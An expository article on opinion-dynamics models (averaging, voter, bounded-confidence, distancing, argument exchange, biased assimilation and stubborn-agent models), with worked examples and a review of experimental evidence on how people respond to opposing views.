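# Simulating public opinion with stubborn agents, fake news and biased recommendation

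## The parts of an opinion-dynamics model

An opinion-dynamics model is a simulation in which artificial people, called agents, hold opinions and change them according to a rule when they meet. Researchers in physics, computer science, sociology and psychology use these models to study how individual encounters produce public opinion. They ask when a population agrees, when it splits, and what changes if some agents resist persuasion, if fake news circulates, or if a platform's recommender (the software that selects whom and what each user sees) favours like-minded people. Each model has four parts: an opinion scale, which sets what values an opinion can take; a network, which sets who can meet whom; an update rule, which sets how an agent's opinion changes after a meeting; and an order of updating, which sets who changes when.

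The field is older than social media. The psychologist John French modelled influence within groups in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave the same idea its best-known form in 1974. Mathematicians came to the subject separately through the voter model, which began in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). Much of the later work addresses a puzzle that Robert Abelson noticed in 1964. A very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, while studies of real communities kept finding two camps. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" (quoted in Hegselmann and Krause, *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, 2002). Modellers are still working on a similar question. They hope to learn which individual habits are enough to produce agreement or a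 lasting split, and how large a change in those habits would tip a population from one to the other.

### Scale, network, timing and end states

The simplest opinion scale has two values, yes and no, and suits a referendum. Surveys use finer scales, such as five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or the whole numbers from 0 to 10 used in the European Social Survey. Most theoretical models represent an opinion as any number between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1. The choice of scale limits which update rules are possible. For example, two agents can average their preferred tax rates, but not their choices between two candidates. Averaging can also produce values such as 6.5, which a respondent can't choose on a whole-number scale. A modeller who compares a continuous model with survey data therefore has to convert between the scales, and should explain how.

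The usual baseline is a complete network, in which every agent can meet every other. This is unrealistic for any large population, but it keeps the mathematics tractable. A square lattice gives each agent four neighbours. Random networks assign links by chance, and scale-free networks have a few hubs with very many links. Links can also run one way, from follower to followed, as on many current platforms.

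Agents can update in random pairs, one pair at a time, or all together in rounds, and this choice can determine whether the population reaches agreement. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues used random pairs, but said that rounds make sense for a panel of experts who hold successive meetings.

A run normally continues until opinions stop changing, or nearly stop. The population has reached consensus if all agents then hold the same opinion, or nearly the same. Fragmentation is the lasting coexistence of two or more different opinions or clusters of opinion. Polarisation is fragmentation into two opposed camps with few agents between them. Published usage varies, however. Noorazar (2020), in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, applies "polarisation" to any outcome with two clusters and keeps "fragmentation" for three or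 more, so clusters at 0.45 and 0.6 would count as polarised although their members barely disagree. There is also not always a unique answer to which of two populations is closer to consensus. Starnini and colleagues compare a population in which 85 per cent oppose a proposal and 15 per cent support it with one in which 80 per cent are neutral and the rest divide evenly between support and opposition. The first has the larger majority, but the disagreements in the second are smaller.

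### Averaging: the DeGroot model

In the DeGroot model every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everybody's opinions, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If three agents start with opinions 0, 0.5 and 1, and each gives a weight of 1/3 to every agent, including itself, then all three have the opinion (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5 after one round.

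Unequal weights slow agreement but rarely prevent it. Hegselmann and Krause state that agents reach consensus from every starting point if, after enough rounds, any two agents have both taken some account of the same agent, directly or through intermediaries. Consensus fails if the population splits into groups that ignore each other, or if two agents each adopt the other's opinion outright and keep swapping forever.

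One example has four agents. Agents 1 and 2 listen only to themselves and each other, as do agents 3 and 4, so each pair reaches agreement, but the two pairs generally disagree with each other. The opinion a pair settles on depends on its weights. Agent 1 splits its weight evenly, while agent 2 gives one third to agent 1 and keeps two thirds for itself. If they start at 0 and 1, they move to 0.5 and 0.67, then to 0.58 and 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.6. This is closer to agent 2's starting opinion because agent 2 gives less weight to the other agent. The DeGroot model is the kind that puzzled Abelson. Without stubborn agents, misinformation or a recommender, it predicts that any reasonably connected population will reach consensus, on a value that gives more weight to the most influential agents' opinions.

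### Copying: the voter model

Yes-or-no opinions can't be averaged, and the simplest rule for them is copying. At each step the program picks an agent at random, picks one of that agent's neighbours at random, and gives the agent the neighbour's opinion. For example, a complete network of ten agents might have three for yes and seven for no. The number of yes agents rises by one if the program picks a no agent (probability 7/10) and then a yes neighbour (3/9), which has a probability of 7/30. It falls by one if the program picks a yes agent (3/10) and then a no neighbour (7/9), which also has a probability of 7/30. The two probabilities are equal at every other split too. The number of yes agents therefore moves up and down at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because no agent holds the other opinion.

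Because the wandering has no drift, the average number of yes agents over many runs stays at three. Every run ends at 0 or 10, so three runs in ten must end at 10. In general, an opinion's chance of taking over the population equals its starting share. *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, by Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, cites this as a classic result. The voter model also predicts consensus in any finite connected population, but chance determines which opinion wins, and the process is slow. In a complete network, the average time to consensus, counted in rounds of one update per agent, grows in proportion to the number of agents.

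Starnini and colleagues add two qualifications. In an infinite population on a three-dimensional lattice, both opinions survive forever. On a network with hubs, the outcome depends on how the program chooses who copies whom. If it picks an agent at random and has that agent copy a neighbour, hubs are copied more often than average agents because they have more neighbours, and an opinion's starting share no longer equals its probability of winning. If the program instead picks a link at random and lets either end copy the other, the two are equal again. Both versions are called the "voter model", so papers that use the term may have simulated different things.

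### Ignoring distant opinions: bounded confidence

As an answer to Abelson's puzzle, two groups independently proposed around 2000 that agents consider only opinions fairly close to their own. The confidence bound is the largest difference in opinion at which two agents still influence each other. Weisbuch and colleagues, who were interested in how environmentally friendly practices spread among European farmers, suggested that people may not even bother to discuss a matter with someone whose view is too different from their own.

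In their version, usually known as the Deffuant model, two random agents with opinions $x$ and $x'$ meet. If the opinions differ by less than the bound $d$, both agents move:

$$x \rightarrow x + \mu(x' - x), \qquad x' \rightarrow x' + \mu(x - x')$$

The number $\mu$, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far two agents move toward each other, with 0.5 meaning full compromise. With a bound of 0.3 and full compromise, agents at 0.2 and 0.4 both move to 0.3, while agents at 0.2 and 0.7 don't move. If $\mu$ were 0.25, the first pair would move to 0.25 and 0.35. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), $\mu$ mostly affects speed in the basic model, although smaller steps also leave fewer outliers.

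In the Hegselmann-Krause model all agents update together. Each one moves to the plain average of all opinions within its bound, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

where $N_i(t)$ is the set of agents within the bound of agent $i$ and $|N_i(t)|$ is their number. Put three agents at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.65, again with a bound of 0.3. The first averages with the second and goes to 0.3. The second has everyone in reach and goes to 0.417. The third averages with the second and goes to 0.525. Now all three are within reach of one another, and the next round brings them together at 0.414.

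Under the Deffuant rule with full compromise, the same three agents can never agree. If 0.2 and 0.4 meet first, they settle at 0.3, which is 0.35 away from the third agent. If 0.4 and 0.65 meet first, they settle at 0.525, which is 0.325 away from the agent at 0.2. Both gaps exceed the bound, so the agents stop influencing each other. The two rules use the same scale, network, bound and starting opinions, and differ only in how the agents meet and average.

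Both models can produce consensus or fragmentation, depending on the bound. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents at random opinions and ran their model with three bounds. At 0.01, 38 opinions survived. At 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and at 0.25 they all agreed. The splits begin at the edges, where an agent near 0 or 1 has neighbours on only one side and so moves inward. Opinions pile up a little way in from each end, and these dense patches pull in agents from the thinner regions around them until a gap wider than the bound opens somewhere in the middle. The agents on each side then average only among themselves, so the gap never closes.

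Lorenz puts the consensus threshold of the Hegselmann-Krause model at a bound of about 0.19. An earlier calculation gave 0.22, possibly because it treated time as continuous or because it divided the opinion scale into an even number of bins, which makes a central cluster easier to split. Both figures apply when every agent can see every other agent. If the number of links per agent does not grow with the population, simulations suggest a threshold of 0.5.

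Averaging never moves an agent outside the range of the starting opinions. The two camps in the Deffuant model typically sit near one third and two thirds of the scale, which is fairly mild polarisation. Camps form at the extremes only if the model starts with extremists or includes another mechanism, such as a rule that pushes opinions apart.

### Why the Deffuant model has several consensus thresholds

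Published values for the bound $d$ above which a population agrees in the Deffuant model include 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5. Weisbuch and colleagues observed a single cluster at bounds above 0.3, but their rule of thumb, that the number of clusters is the integer part of $1/(2d)$, puts the change from two clusters to one at 0.25. Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus*, found a threshold of 0.5 on complete, lattice, random and scale-free networks.

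These results are compatible because the two teams counted differently. Fortunato checked whether every agent agreed, while the Deffuant group, as Lorenz reports, ignored clusters of a single agent. If the bound is 0.4, for example, nearly everyone gathers around 0.5, but an agent at 0.05 who happened to have few early meetings is then 0.45 away from the crowd and can never join it. With a bound above 0.5, no agent can be stranded this way, because every opinion between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the centre.

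Ben-Naim and colleagues showed that the stragglers are a regular feature of the model and no accident of small samples. They solved equations for the limit of a very large population. Their paper fixes the bound at 1 and varies the width of the opinion range; converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the first stages are these:

| Confidence bound | Clusters at the end |
|---|---|
| above 0.5 | one |
| 0.267 to 0.5 | one large cluster in the centre and a tiny one near each end |
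| 0.222 to 0.267 | two large clusters and a tiny one near each end |

At still lower bounds, a new central cluster appears and the pattern repeats. Each tiny cluster holds less than half a per cent of the population, so a simulation with 200 agents may well show none. In Fortunato's runs with 10,000 agents in a complete network, full consensus almost never occurred at bounds up to about 0.46 and always occurred above 0.5. Just below 0.5, all but a few agents agreed.

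Nicolas Lanchier proved the value of 0.5 for one network, an infinite line of agents who each meet only their two neighbours and whose starting opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *The Deffuant model on Z with higher-dimensional opinion spaces* (2014) sets out his result that the agents reach consensus with probability 1 when the bound is above 0.5, while below 0.5 the line breaks into finite blocks that agree only internally. A single outlier can cut the line. The value also depends on the even spread of starting opinions. Häggström and Hirscher worked out the critical bound for other starting distributions in *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model* (2013).

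For most questions about public opinion, the lower threshold, near 0.27, is the useful one, because a society in which 99 per cent agree has reached consensus in the ordinary sense. But papers do not always state which clusters they count, and without that information their thresholds are hard to compare. *Persuasion dynamics* states that its figures cover only large clusters, and notes that some authors count groups of any size, even a single agent.

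### Explaining an outcome and predicting one

A run that ends in two camps shows that its assumptions can produce two camps, but not that real camps arose that way. The four DeGroot agents and the Hegselmann-Krause population with a bound of 0.15 end up similarly divided, but the two models lead to opposite advice about whether to increase contact. The DeGroot agents are divided because the two pairs have no contact, so all four would eventually agree if agent 2 started listening to agent 3. The Hegselmann-Krause camps already see each other's opinions but ignore them, so more contact would not unite them.

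Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, defends models that explain without forecasting. His example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but cannot predict when and where the next one will strike. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that scientists have always judged explanations partly by their predictions, and that modellers should not exempt themselves from this test. The reply's argument is stronger, at least for models meant to describe real populations. Plate tectonics does predict a great deal, such as where earthquakes will be common. An opinion model need not forecast next month's poll, but it should correctly predict something its builder did not put in, such as how the number of camps changes when people become more open to distant views.

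Accurate forecasts are not always enough either. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) separates prediction from explanation with the example of a barometer, whose reading helps to predict the weather but does not produce it. A good record may be all that a user needs where forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but for an intervention that nobody has tried, the model's mechanism must itself be believable. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) observes that researchers rarely use prediction to check opinion-dynamics models, and argues that a model which often predicts badly should not guide policy. A modeller who advises a platform on a new kind of recommender has no record of the change to test a forecast against, so the advice can be no better than the model's update rule, which specifies how people respond to one another.

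## Choosing how agents respond to disagreement

Averaging keeps every opinion within the starting range because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest opinions being averaged. A confidence bound doesn't change this, since it only leaves some opinions out of the average.

The camps that form under a confidence bound are also fragile. In *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, Mäs and Flache (2013) took a bounded-confidence model with a bound of 0.2 and added a 1 per cent chance of influence between agents further apart than that. Camps still formed, but they eventually merged. A modeller who wants lasting camps that drift towards the ends of the scale needs a rule that lets a meeting push an opinion outwards. The push comes from opponents in distancing, from allies in argument exchange, and from the way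 an agent weighs evidence in biased assimilation.

### Distancing

Jager and Amblard added distancing to the Deffuant model in 2005. Agents within the confidence bound still compromise, but agents whose opinions differ by more than a second, larger threshold move apart:

$$x \rightarrow x + \mu(x - x'), \qquad x' \rightarrow x' + \mu(x' - x)$$

With a strength $\mu$ of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, agents at 0.3 and 0.8 are 0.5 apart, which exceeds the threshold, so each moves outwards by 0.05, to 0.25 and 0.85. If they meet again, the gap is 0.6 and they move to 0.19 and 0.91. Every meeting widens the gap by a fifth, and the formula would put the upper agent above 1 at the fourth. The program therefore has to cut opinions off at the ends of the scale or shrink the steps near them, and a modeller should report which method it uses.

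Agents whose disagreement falls between the two thresholds ignore each other. According to Starnini and colleagues, polarisation is strongest when the confidence bound is small and this zone of indifference is narrow. They also cite a result by Cornacchia and colleagues (2020) that when the two thresholds are equal, leaving no such zone, the population always ends in either consensus or two uniform camps.

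The switch from attraction to repulsion need not be abrupt. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, use a single formula for an agent with opinion $x$ that sees an opinion $x'$:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha\,(1 - \gamma|x' - x|)\,(x' - x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the persuasiveness of the message and $\gamma$ sets how quickly influence weakens with distance. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent averages. If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, distant opinions still attract, but less strongly relative to their distance. Above 1, influence turns negative once the gap exceeds $1/\gamma$, so with a $\gamma$ of 2, agents more than half the scale apart repel each other. Researchers can estimate $\gamma$ from experimental data instead of assuming how agents respond to disagreement.

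### Argument exchange

In Mäs and Flache's model, an agent holds a fixed number of arguments, and its opinion is their average, with +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each against. Four arguments in favour and two against give an opinion of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. When two agents meet, one adopts a random argument from the other and forgets the argument it has gone longest without hearing.

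Suppose two agents both have an opinion of 0.33 but hold entirely different arguments. If each learns a new argument in favour and forgets one against, each then has five in favour and one against, and both opinions rise to 0.67. Under averaging they would have stayed at 0.33, because they already agreed.

The swap can also go the other way. The partner passes on an argument in favour with probability 4/6. If the forgotten argument is equally likely to be any of the six, it is one against with probability 2/6, so the opinion rises with probability 2/9. The opinion falls if the agent learns an argument against (2/6) and forgets one in favour (4/6), which also has probability 2/9. A single conversation between these two agents is therefore equally likely to move the opinion towards the extreme or away from it. The split depends on who meets whom. Agents that have moved to one side mostly meet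 others on that side, and once nobody in a group holds a counterargument, its members can't learn one from each other.

The preference for similar partners is called homophily, and an exponent $h$ sets its strength in the model. For an agent at 1, a partner at 0 counts as half as similar as a partner at 1, so the agent is $2^h$ times less likely to choose the partner at 0. That is 8 times less likely when $h$ is 3 and 512 times when $h$ is 9. With $h$ at 9, Mäs and Flache started 100 agents at 0, each with five arguments for and five against. After about 30,000 meetings, nearly all were at −1 or +1, in two groups of similar size. From the same start, opinions would not have changed in an averaging model or a distancing model.

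By contrast, weaker homophily led to consensus in every run when $h$ was below 3, and in all but one when $h$ was 3, with 20 agents per population and 500 runs per setting. Mäs and Flache doubt that homophily in real life is strong enough to explain, on its own, growing American divisions over issues such as abortion.

Argument exchange is one form of directional updating, in which an agent moves towards the side that a message supports, whatever its current opinion. Other versions leave out the arguments, so a positive message simply raises the agent's opinion and a negative one lowers it. All versions need a scale with a meaningful neutral point, so they suit questions people are for or against, but not, say, the preferred date of an election.

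Directional updating and distancing are easy to confuse in data. Someone at −0.4 who hears a speaker at −0.2 and moves to −0.5 may be distancing themselves from the speaker, or may just as well have learned another argument for their own side. A test to tell the two rules apart must include messages from the other side of the neutral point.

### Biased assimilation

People sometimes accept evidence that fits their view and pick holes in evidence that doesn't. Dandekar and colleagues built this habit into the DeGroot model in 2013. For an agent with opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 and one contact with opinion $s$, with equal weights, the rule as Starnini and colleagues give it becomes:

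$$x \rightarrow \frac{x + x^b s}{1 + x^b s + (1-x)^b(1-s)}$$

The agent treats its contact's opinion as evidence of strength $s$ for position 1 and $1 - s$ for position 0. It multiplies each part by its own leaning towards that position raised to the power $b$, where $b$ sets the strength of the bias. When $b$ is 0, the formula is plain averaging.

Two agents at 0.3 and 0.7 who see the same balanced source, at 0.5, move to 0.4 and 0.6 if they have no bias. With a $b$ of 1 they stay where they are, and with a $b$ of 2 they move further apart, to about 0.27 and 0.73. The rule also makes agents who already agree more extreme. For example, two agents at 0.7 who meet with a $b$ of 1 both move to about 0.75.

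If the agents at 0.3 and 0.7 meet each other instead, they move closer when $b$ is 1, to 0.36 and 0.64. When $b$ is 2 they don't move, and when it is 3 they move apart, to 0.28 and 0.72. So even after the modeller has chosen the rule, the value of $b$ determines whether contact between opponents reduces or increases their disagreement.

A similar bias can apply to arguments. In Banisch and Shamon's version of the argument model, an agent is less likely to accept an argument the further it lies from the agent's opinion. Starnini and colleagues report that if this bias is strong enough, the agents can polarise without homophily, the most doubtful requirement of the original model.

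### What people do when they meet an opponent

The most direct tests of distancing are two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, first asked sociology students to rate their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then showed each student one other person's opinion on one of the issues, asked for the student's own opinion again, and repeated this with new people and issues. The 89 students in the analysis had 617 encounters.

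On average, the students moved towards the other opinion, and they moved further when the gap was larger. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 10 points at a gap of 50 and no reversal at wide gaps. Students who already agreed perfectly with the other person moved away by 4.35 points on average. But when there is no gap, any change counts as a move away, so this may only reflect students answering slightly differently the second time.

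The other experiment, with 100 students and 850 interactions, tested whether dislike triggers distancing. Before some encounters, the researchers showed participants unflattering facts about their partner, for example that the partner had exploited them in a game or chosen to send them a stigmatising message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7 per cent of these participants moved away from it, compared with 7.4 per cent in the control condition, a difference that chance could easily explain. About a third moved closer in both conditions, and 58 per cent did not change their answer.

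This is good evidence against distancing as a general reaction to disagreement, but weaker evidence about how people react to political enemies. The manipulation lowered the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still above the midpoint, and the researchers deliberately kept group labels out of the experiments.

The results also count against bounded confidence, since the students did not ignore distant opinions. Evidence on this point is mixed. Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette (2015) in which differences in confidence, not opinion, determined whether people kept their view, compromised or adopted the other person's. They also cite an experiment on wealth redistribution by Balietti and colleagues (2021), in which people converged more with peers they felt close to.

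In the Groningen data, most people did not change their opinions at all, so a model in which every agent shifts a little at every meeting matches the average change but not how individuals behave. A further round of influence from the same partner also had a smaller effect, whereas most models keep the strength of influence constant across meetings. Instead of writing an update formula, a modeller can use the published code for *A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model*, which changes opinions according to the Groningen data.

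Keijzer and colleagues looked for distancing where it should be easier to find. Through Facebook ads, they recruited 199 Dutch users interested in politics and showed them short texts for or against government action on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals. They estimated that attraction turns into repulsion when the gap in opinion reaches about 80 per cent of the scale. They call the evidence for repulsion weak, and it was consistent with no repulsion at all. In a follow-up a week later, with fewer answers, the estimate was 73 per cent.

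The wording of the texts had a clearer immediate effect than the size of the disagreement. Some texts stressed harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others stressed loyalty, authority and purity, which appeal more to the right. According to the fitted model, the most right-wing respondents moved away from a text about harm and fairness even if they had already agreed with its position. This effect had faded a week later. If it is real, a model should make agents move away in response to signs of group membership as well as the size of the disagreement.

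In their other study, 272 respondents read posts by earlier participants instead of the researchers' texts. Their changes in opinion were statistically indistinguishable from those in a control group that read nothing. The best estimate of the effect of one encounter with a stranger's ordinary post may be close to zero.

Field experiments on platforms have produced mixed results. Bail and colleagues (2018) used bots to show Twitter users messages from the other political side, and conservatives became more extreme. This is the best-known evidence for distancing, or "backfire", in a natural setting. Starnini and colleagues describe such effects as far from universal and hard to predict.

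*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards members of the opposing political group). The two results are compatible, because a person can become firmer in a position and less hostile to those who reject it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 American Facebook users that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Given these results, making agents move strongly away from moderately different opinions is a poor default for a model.

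### What people do among allies

Mäs and Flache tested argument exchange with groups of eight people who had to choose a site for a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. Every participant received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. They then had three exchanges with people who leaned the same way, followed by four with people who leaned the other way. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments, and some both.

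The rules make opposite predictions for this sequence. Under distancing, allies don't change each other's opinions, while opponents push each other further apart. Under argument exchange, allies push each other towards the extremes, while opponents bring each other back towards the middle. The table gives the average change per exchange in polarisation, measured from the differences between participants' opinions.

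| Participants exchanged | With allies | With opponents |
|---|---|---|
| opinions only | −0.21 (not significant) | −1.01 |
| arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| opinions and arguments | +1.91 | −2.74 |

The results match what argument exchange predicts and show no sign of distancing. However, the design favoured this result. All participants who leaned towards the same town had received the same counterargument, so an ally could offer new support but no new reason for doubt. The experiment shows that sharing new arguments can make like-minded people more extreme, while sharing opinions alone does not. It didn't test how often the new arguments that real allies share are this one-sided. The sample was also small, with 96 people in 12 groups after the researchers dropped six groups whose initial opinions had not followed the arguments they received.

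Starnini and colleagues report a similar result from a more realistic test, in which Hobolt and colleagues (2024) had people in the United Kingdom discuss immigration policy over Zoom, in groups with the same or mixed ideologies. Opinions became more extreme and affective polarisation rose in the like-minded groups, while affective polarisation fell in the mixed ones.

Survey experiments are useful for studying biased assimilation because a researcher can control which arguments a respondent reads and measure the opinion before and after. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, combine such data with their argument model. Earlier work had already used experimental data to estimate the parameters of the biased processing. Their rule therefore has more empirical support than an exponent chosen because it produces interesting simulation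 runs.

In *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) built their rule from the opinion changes they observed instead of choosing one in advance. In their data, people with extreme opinions changed much less than people with neutral ones. Their model produced polarisation from an unpolarised start.

Agents can gather at the extremes without repelling each other if they move more slowly there. Suppose agents move at random between a neutral position and two extremes, and in each round 40 per cent of neutral agents leave their position but only 10 per cent of extreme agents do. The flows balance when the two extremes together hold four times as many agents as the neutral position. A modeller who sees responses clustered at both ends of a survey scale should try this explanation before adding repulsion to the model.

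### Matching the rule to the question

Averaging is enough for studying how a committee or a neighbourhood reaches a compromise, preferably with many agents who keep their opinions at any given meeting. Argument exchange suits questions about radicalisation within like-minded groups, provided the issue has two sides and people exchange reasons. Biased assimilation is better when everyone sees the same news and the question is why they draw different conclusions from it. Distancing fits conflicts between hostile groups, but the modeller should make it depend on group identity or set the threshold high, near the 80 per cent that Keijzer and colleagues estimated.

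The choice matters most when a model is supposed to say whether opponents should have more contact:

| Update rule | Allies meet | Distant opponents meet |
|---|---|---|
| averaging | no change if they agree | move closer |
| bounded confidence | no change if they agree | ignore each other |
| distancing | no change if they agree | move further apart |
| argument exchange | can become more extreme | tend to become more moderate |
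| biased assimilation | become more extreme | move closer if the bias is weak, apart if it is strong |

Technology executives have disagreed about how people respond to opposing views. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, said in 2018 that the company contributed to filter bubbles, in which users see mostly views like their own, and needed to fix this. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had argued a year earlier that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarisation. Breaking up filter bubbles would work if people average their opinions or exchange arguments, but it would deepen polarisation, as Zuckerberg warned, if they distance themselves from views they disagree with.

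Keijzer and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with 50 agents by varying how much disagreement triggered repulsion. When modest disagreements triggered it, letting agents meet about 80 per cent of the population, instead of only those with the closest opinions, split them into two camps at the extremes. When only very large disagreements triggered it, the same change produced consensus. With values from the researchers' first Facebook study, wider contact reduced polarisation across 10,000 runs. This result favours Dorsey's view, but the values came from texts the researchers had written, and the study with ordinary users' posts found no reliable influence in either direction.

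Data on who talks to whom cannot by itself show how agents should respond to disagreement. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) point out that studies of echo chambers, or closed like-minded circles, have not separated hostile interactions from friendly ones. A reply that mocks an opponent and a reply that concedes a point both count as contact across camps, though they may call for opposite update rules. Until a modeller knows which kind of contact an intervention would create, it is safest to simulate the intervention under both averaging and distancing. If contact helps under only one of these rules, the results do not yet justify recommending it.

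## Adding agents who resist persuasion

The update rules described so far apply to every agent in the same way. In real populations, party activists, lobbyists and automated accounts keep promoting one opinion whatever they hear, while many other people shift a little in conversation but stay close to their initial view. A modeller can represent the first group as completely stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and the second as partly stubborn agents, which always give some weight to their initial opinion.

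The terminology is inconsistent. Noorazar found completely stubborn agents called "leader", "media", "stubborn agent" and "inflexible agent". "Closed-minded" is more confusing, because some papers use it for an agent that never changes its opinion and others for one with a small confidence bound.

### Completely stubborn agents in the DeGroot model

In DeGroot averaging, a completely stubborn agent gives a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to everyone else. If there is only one such agent, everybody ends up agreeing with it. *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2020) proved this for any population in which the ordinary agents all influence one another, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one of them gives the stubborn agent some weight. An earlier proof had required every ordinary agent to give the stubborn agent some weight.

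An ordinary agent's opinion is always a weighted average of the ordinary agents' starting opinions and the stubborn agent's opinion. Over the rounds, weight shifts from the starting opinions to the stubborn agent's opinion. It never shifts back, because the stubborn agent ignores the others' opinions, so the ordinary agents all end up with the stubborn agent's opinion.

This can take a long time. Suppose that in each round, 99 of 100 ordinary agents adopt the average of all 100 opinions. The remaining agent gives 10 per cent of its weight to a stubborn agent and spreads the rest evenly over the same 100 opinions. The gap between the average opinion and the stubborn agent's then shrinks by a thousandth per round, and takes about 693 rounds to halve. In a model of an election campaign with ten rounds of conversation, it would shrink by only 1 per cent. A paper that reports where opinions end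 up should therefore also report how long they take to get there.

Two opposed stubborn agents produce lasting disagreement instead. Put four agents in a line, with stubborn agents at the ends holding the opinions 1 and 0. Between them are agent $a$, next to the 1, and agent $b$, next to the 0. Each of these adopts the average of its two neighbours, so opinions come to rest when

$$a = \frac{1 + b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a + 0}{2}$$

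Substituting the second equation into the first gives $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$. If both start at 0.5, they move to 0.75 and 0.25, then to 0.625 and 0.375, and continue towards these values. Any other starting opinions lead to the same values. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is stubborn, and they influence each other in every round, but they disagree forever because each also hears a source whose opinion never changes.

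### Opinions as voltages

The chain behaves like an electrical circuit. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, set out the correspondence for a model in which agents post at random times. An agent's expected opinion $\theta_i$ corresponds to a voltage, and the rate $p_{ji}$ at which agent $j$ communicates with agent $i$ corresponds to a conductance, which measures how easily current flows. A stubborn agent is a fixed voltage source. Opinions are at rest when the currents into each ordinary agent cancel:

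$$\sum_j p_{ji}(\theta_j - \theta_i) = 0$$

The chain is then three equal resistors between 1 volt and 0 volts. The voltage drops by a third of a volt across each resistor, which puts $a$ at 2/3 and $b$ at 1/3. If $a$ and $b$ communicate half as often, the middle resistance doubles and half of the voltage drop occurs there, so the two agents settle at 0.75 and 0.25. Reducing their contact widens their disagreement from 1/3 to 1/2, even though nobody has become more stubborn.

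A resistor conducts equally well in both directions, so the circuit analogy does not fit one-way links, where a person follows an account that does not follow them back. For these links, a modeller should solve the equations instead of drawing the circuit.

Hunter and Zaman used the equations to choose which accounts a stubborn agent should target. Their algorithm picks targets one at a time, choosing the account that shifts the average opinion most at each step. In calculations on real Twitter networks with tens of thousands of users, a small number of stubborn agents produced a noticeable shift. This is an estimate of the influence possible under the model, not a measurement of influence on actual users.

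### Partial stubbornness: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

The standard model of partial stubbornness comes from a sociologist and a mathematician, Friedkin and Johnsen, who published it in 1990. Each agent mixes what it hears with its own starting view:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t) + (1 - \lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, as in the DeGroot model, and $\lambda_i$ is agent $i$'s susceptibility. An agent with susceptibility 1 follows the DeGroot rule, and one with susceptibility 0 always keeps its starting view.

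Two agents start with views 0 and 1. Each has a susceptibility of 0.5 and listens only to the other. Their views settle where $x_1 = 0.5x_2$ and $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5$, which gives $x_1 = 1/3$ and $x_2 = 2/3$. Both agents are at 0.5 after one round, but they are at 0.25 and 0.75 after two, and at 0.375 and 0.625 after three. A program that stops as soon as all agents agree would stop after the first round and report a consensus, even though the agents would disagree again in the next round.

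These are the same resting values as in the chain. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains why by showing that the model is equivalent to one in which each starting view is held by a separate agent that never changes it. A partly stubborn agent is therefore equivalent to an ordinary agent with a private stubborn neighbour, so the voltage analogy applies to it too.

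For a whole population, the resting opinions are

$$x^* = (I - \Lambda W)^{-1}(I - \Lambda)\,x(0)$$

where $W$ is the table of weights, $\Lambda$ has the susceptibilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula works if every agent is either partly stubborn itself or influenced, directly or through others, by an agent that is. It makes each final opinion a weighted average of the starting views. In the two-agent example, each agent's own view has a weight of 2/3 and the other agent's view has 1/3.

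Even a little stubbornness prevents these two agents from agreeing exactly, but the remaining gap may be too small to matter. If both have susceptibility $\lambda$, their final opinions differ by $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.82 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.05 when $\lambda = 0.9$.

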